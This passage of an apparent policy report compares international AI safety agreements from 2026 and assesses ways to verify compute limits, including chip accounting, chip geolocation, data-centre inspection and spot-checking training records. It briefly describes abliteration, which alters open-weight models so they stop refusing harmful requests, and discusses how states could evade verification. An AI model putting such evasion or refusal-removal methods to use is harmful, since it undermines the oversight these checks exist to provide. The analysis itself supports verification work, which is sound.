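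The three may have joined overnight, since the declaration remained open to new signatures. However, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color, the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly the host and the eight others that took part in the meeting, so the Dutch officials may have listed participants as signatories. The uncertainty matters most for Britain, which wants to lead the next negotiation.

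The official texts also differ on verification. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version leaves it out. An enforceable agreement would need a single authoritative text and a single list of parties.

### Voluntary and binding commitments

A voluntary text is quicker to agree on and easier to revise than a treaty, which helps when the technology changes every few months. An American president can also endorse a voluntary text without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. But a promise matters most when it becomes expensive to keep, and a government or company can ignore a voluntary one at that point.

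The Paris Call makes some promises firmer than others. Developers "commit" to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, and governments commit to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers. But developers only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a way of altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The signatories also only recognise the value of a common classification of incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on them would help.

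*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power, and notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. The criticism is fair, but signatories do promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. If several countries wrote the same standard into their own laws, it would bind developers without a treaty.

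### Including the companies

Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, and their signatures partly make up for the absence of the countries where most frontier computing takes place. A promise from OpenAI to build shutdown mechanisms could have an effect inside American data centres even though the US government did not sign.

A company can only make promises about what it controls, and its competitors may not make any, as when Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris text also asks developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that already gives evaluators little access could claim to comply without changing anything. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how the signatories would enforce the commitments.

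The US-China talks involve only governments, which can control exports, punish companies and speak for their armed forces. Governments know less than the companies about what is happening in training. A practical arrangement would have governments accept the obligations and consult developers on technical details. The rules would then still apply if a company changed its management or withdrew its support.

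### Broad texts and narrow ones

The declaration from Macron's meeting covered evaluation, liability, open weights, incidents and whistleblowers. The United States and China started with a much narrower proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York in September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel when they met later that month, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

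Keeping chips out of the talks was probably necessary, because there might be no channel if each side had demanded concessions on chips before exchanging warnings. The separation has limits, however. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

A broad agreement allows governments to exchange concessions. For example, a country without its own AI industry might accept limits on open-weight models in return for cheap computing power. But a dispute about one clause can delay all the others. Several narrow agreements would suit frontier AI better for now, because each needs different members. A warning system works best if every country joins, while a limit on training could begin with two.

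### What governments want

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI and avoid international regulators. A White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent has been more open to cooperation on specific risks, and said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

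According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also said the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his account and also quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, but only on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and without a published text, it is unclear whether it would, for example, let a person approve a list of targets in the morning and leave an AI system to attack them for the rest of the day.

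China supports keeping AI under human control but opposes American control of the hardware it runs on. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Two Chinese ministries opposed the new chip rules. Beijing has also favoured a larger international role than Washington has. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, although China later backed the Carolina Principles, which advise against new regulators.

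Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the British government would seek a broader agreement on common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing a dedicated AI law. According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), Britain presents itself as an honest broker. The drawback of negotiating first is that Britain would be asking other governments to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require.

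In a post translated by NDTV (2026), Macron named three priorities after the Paris meeting: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and making developers accountable. The European Union takes a similar position. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, told an interviewer after the G20 ministers' meeting that governments should prepare together for risks such as attacks by rogue models, Business Standard reported. Yet Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* found no official EU representative on the list of participants in Paris. This is odd because, outside the United States and China, the EU has the strongest powers over frontier developers.

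Many governments in the global South want both access to AI and protection from it. Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, where Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, and the summit's Call to Action asked governments and investors to put more money into the South's AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed a similar demand for wider access at the summit in India, as Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reported.

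These demands give negotiators something to trade. A regional computing centre could train local models and also run safety tests in local languages, so the richer countries paying for it would get better safety evidence in return. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also propose a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to attend the UN talks.

### The Manchester Compact and the Miami summit

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The compact would be based on the four principles he gave MPs in November. He admitted that the world could not wait until the summit to act, The Straits Times reported.

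But his government is working on a slow timetable. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report from early December, describes a two-stage plan. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, and only later a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. A Labour MP told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought the four principles needed a lot of work.

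As of 4 December, the G20 leaders were due to meet in Florida later that month and consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again there. Politico's sources did not expect a separate session on technology. British officials planned to promote Burnham's principles in private conversations and leave detailed negotiations until 2027.

The table compares what each text or forum offers. A dash means that public accounts mention nothing on the subject.

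| Text or forum | Thresholds | Mitigation | Audit | Shared results | Incidents | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles | – | – | Governments and industry to vet new technology together | – | – | Non-binding |
| US-China dialogue | Alert level unpublished | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | – | Testing practices | Direct alert channel | – |
| Paris Call | No shared risk limits | Shutdown mechanisms | Independent evaluation where appropriate | Public directory of non-sensitive findings | Common classification welcomed | National authorities; no sanctions |
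| Bridgetown summit | – | Support for human control of frontier models | UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants independent evaluation | – | He wants openness about incidents and near misses | He wants independent oversight within a year |
| UN Global Dialogue | Co-leads want agreed capability levels | Co-leads want published safety protocols | Co-leads want tests before release | – | Co-leads want monitoring and reports | – |
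| Manchester Compact, proposed | – | Human control | Independent checks on developers | – | Developers to report | Undecided |

Five of the six address incidents, and the US-China alert channel is one of the most concrete arrangements in the table. This fits the earlier conclusion that information is the easiest thing for governments to share. But public statements about the channel do not explain who will staff it or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

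No entry in the compliance column provides for inspections or penalties, and some of the promises would be impossible to check as written. For example, inspectors cannot measure whether humans control an AI system "at every level", but they could check a narrower rule, such as a requirement that two named employees approve any training run above a certain size.

### Declarations

Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model until an approved evaluator has examined the developer's safeguards. Each state would first declare its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and every training run above a reporting threshold set below 10^26 operations.

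Declarations list what each side admits to having. Inspectors can compare them with later evidence, but the declarations alone cannot show what a state has left out. They would reveal commercial plans and perhaps the location of computers the armed forces use, so the parties would probably exchange them in confidence.

Exchanging declarations needs no new technology. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission when a model meets its compute threshold, and governments could start exchanging such notices now. A false declaration would also be useful evidence, because an undeclared stock of 20,000 chips is much more suspicious if its owner has just signed a statement denying that it exists.

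### Accounting for chips and computing power

Inspectors would next compare the declarations with the supply of chips. For each country, the sum is simple:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips

A large gap between the number of chips supplied and the number declared would suggest hidden chips. This check is promising because few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment for producing them. Manufacturers could register every chip's serial number and record each sale, but the records would reveal how many chips each customer buys, which competitors would like to know.

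Chip accounting is not yet accurate enough to support an agreement between rivals. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were gathered in one place and each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. China also makes some AI chips itself, which foreign sales records would not cover.

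A chip can help to show where it is by answering a coded message from a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server within 8 milliseconds must be less than 800 kilometres from it. The chip's owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone extracts its secret key and answers from elsewhere. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips. An agreement would have to make such software compulsory and protect it from tampering.

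Inspectors also can't tell from a chip's location who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, for example, which is the kind of remote access that the US government's November rules restrict. Data-centre operators would therefore have to identify their large customers and report how much computing each one used.

Small errors in these accounts could hide a large amount of computing. A centre with 100,000 of the chips in the example needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, so an operator who secretly diverted 8% of its computing time could reach the same total in a year. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

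### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers and examine the cables between machines. Large training runs usually need very fast connections, so the cabling helps indicate whether a building is suitable for them. Meters can show whether the site uses about as much electricity as its declared equipment should.

Satellites help find sites that a state has not declared. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment at a site of that size are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 chips would need only 14 megawatts and might look like a factory, but it would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. Satellite monitoring therefore mainly slows cheating. A state could link several small sites to train faster, though this makes training harder to organise.

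Inspectors can already count and photograph chips, but rival states have not agreed to let each other's inspectors in. A visit might expose the layout of a sensitive building or the data of unrelated customers, and the host would worry that inspectors could plant surveillance devices. Inspectors could use equipment that both sides had built and examined together. Even then, counting the chips would not show what they had computed before the visit.

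### Checking training records

Inspectors need records that the developer cannot rewrite later. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the weights. The developer also keeps a transcript of the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose parts of the transcript at random, repeat the calculation, and check whether they get the recorded result.

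The developer can reduce the computing needed for inspection by dividing the run into short pieces. Suppose it has 10,000 equal pieces and the developer has falsified 200 of them, or 2%. Inspectors who repeat 100 pieces chosen at random have about a 13% chance of missing every false one, while using only 1% of the original run's computing. If they repeat 300, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

These checks could show that a declared run used the computing power and data that the developer claimed, but not that the finished model was safe. A developer might also omit a whole run from its records, so inspectors would add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Repeating a calculation tends to give slightly different results because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors must tolerate these differences without letting a developer use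 them to hide cheating.

Training records contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, including its data, methods and weights. A neutral computer could run the checks and report only whether they passed, but both states would have to trust it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people. They conclude that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attackers.

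In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), the American analysts Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up work on verification so that parties that distrust each other can make agreements. They also want it to extend the American lead over China, partly to increase its leverage in negotiations. The two aims may conflict if China sees verification as a way to preserve that lead. Joint research on inspection equipment would test whether China does, without committing either side to an agreement.

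### Whistleblowers

A state that hides a data centre still needs people to build and run it. An engineer may know that a declared research project is really a prohibited training run, which no satellite could detect. Inspectors can also learn from interviews that staff do not recognise the procedures described in the documents.

Whistleblowing works to some extent now, and the secure channels promised in the Paris Call would extend it. But legal protection for whistleblowers usually doesn't extend across borders. An engineer in either the United States or China who told the other government about a secret AI project could go to prison for espionage. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An AI agreement would need to name an international office that employees could lawfully contact,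 and require both states to protect employees who do so.

Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used those claims to help justify its 2003 invasion of Iraq. A tip should therefore lead to an inspection, and only the inspection's findings should justify a penalty.

No single method is reliable enough, but together they could make cheating much riskier. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 78% of the time. In the earlier game between two countries, skipping a mitigation was worth 1 point more than adopting it. To deter skipping, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 points with one of these methods but only about 1.3 with all three. The gain would be smaller if a country could evade several methods at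 once with the same trick, such as hiding a whole building.

### Nuclear inspection

Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the declaration. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, which gives inspectors a specific quantity to look for.

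Iraq showed the weakness of relying on what states declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme, some of it at a nuclear complex they had visited regularly. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which participating states give inspectors wider access and let them take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. An AI agreement should include similar access from the start.

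Model weights are harder to control than plutonium, which is heavy, radioactive, difficult to make and impossible to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Chips are a better equivalent of nuclear material, but counting them would not recover stolen weights. Offices, hospitals and film studios also use chips, so inspectors would have to distinguish prohibited work from a huge amount of ordinary computing. No amount of computing is as clear a threshold for danger as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and more efficient training methods keep reducing the amount a developer needs.

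The politics also differ, because IAEA inspections apply most strictly to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas the first parties to an AI agreement would be the two leading powers. Arms control between the United States and Russia is a closer parallel, and it shows that inspections can work between rivals, but only while both still want the agreement. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

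### Aviation safety audits of states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how governments supervise aviation, whereas aircraft certification examines a manufacturer's design. Its auditors check whether a country has suitable laws, enough qualified inspectors, a working licensing system, and a way to make airlines correct faults. ICAO publishes the results and warns other countries about serious problems.

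In 2015, ICAO identified a significant safety concern in Thailand's system for licensing airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the US authorities downgraded the country's safety rating. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017 after Thailand reformed its system, but the country did not regain the top American rating until 2025. ICAO's findings mattered because other governments acted on them, since ICAO itself had no power to fine Thailand or ground its aircraft.

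This is a good model for checking whether countries supervise AI developers properly. A visiting team could ask whether the national authority can enter a developer's premises, employs people who understand the tests, and follows up on incidents. Much of this evidence would be less secret than model weights, and the countries where developers operate could start with these checks before agreeing on inspections of training.

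But ICAO's auditors measure governments against detailed standards that the industry has developed over decades, and frontier AI has no equivalent. Governments can also bar a foreign airline from their airports fairly easily, but they cannot exclude an open-weight model in the same way, and few would want to cut off the American AI services on which their companies depend. A poor rating would put far more pressure on a small country that needs access to foreign markets than on the United States.

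### Peer review against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, shows that rules can have force without being a treaty. It publishes 40 recommendations on matters such as identifying customers and reporting suspicious payments. Experts from other countries examine a government's laws, visit the country to see how well they work in practice, and write a report for the members to discuss and adopt. A country that never enforces a good law should therefore get a poor mark.

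Countries with serious weaknesses can end up on a public "grey list", and foreign banks then become more careful about dealing with them. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and carried out 34 agreed actions to get off it.

Britain could borrow much from this system for the Manchester Compact. G20 members could adopt a few measurable standards, review one another's enforcement and publish the results. Members would not need to give inspectors their companies' model weights, and countries outside the G20 could join later. Just as banks are cautious under the existing system, governments and large customers might be reluctant to buy AI services from countries with poor reviews.

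The comparison fails when the country under review is too important for others to avoid. In 2016 the FATF found that the United States did far too little to identify the real owners of companies, but it has never put the country on its grey list. Many AI users could not easily give up American models, just as banks cannot easily give up dollars. Peer review would therefore work best on the countries that matter least to frontier training, unless the largest powers accepted it voluntarily.

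Speed is another difficulty. The FATF has moved to a six-year cycle of reviews. If major models continue to appear about every 110 days, around 20 would be released between one review and the next. Reviewers on that schedule could still learn whether a government has competent inspectors and uses its powers, since these change slowly. But the parties would need year-round monitoring to find out whether a particular developer has broken a limit on training.
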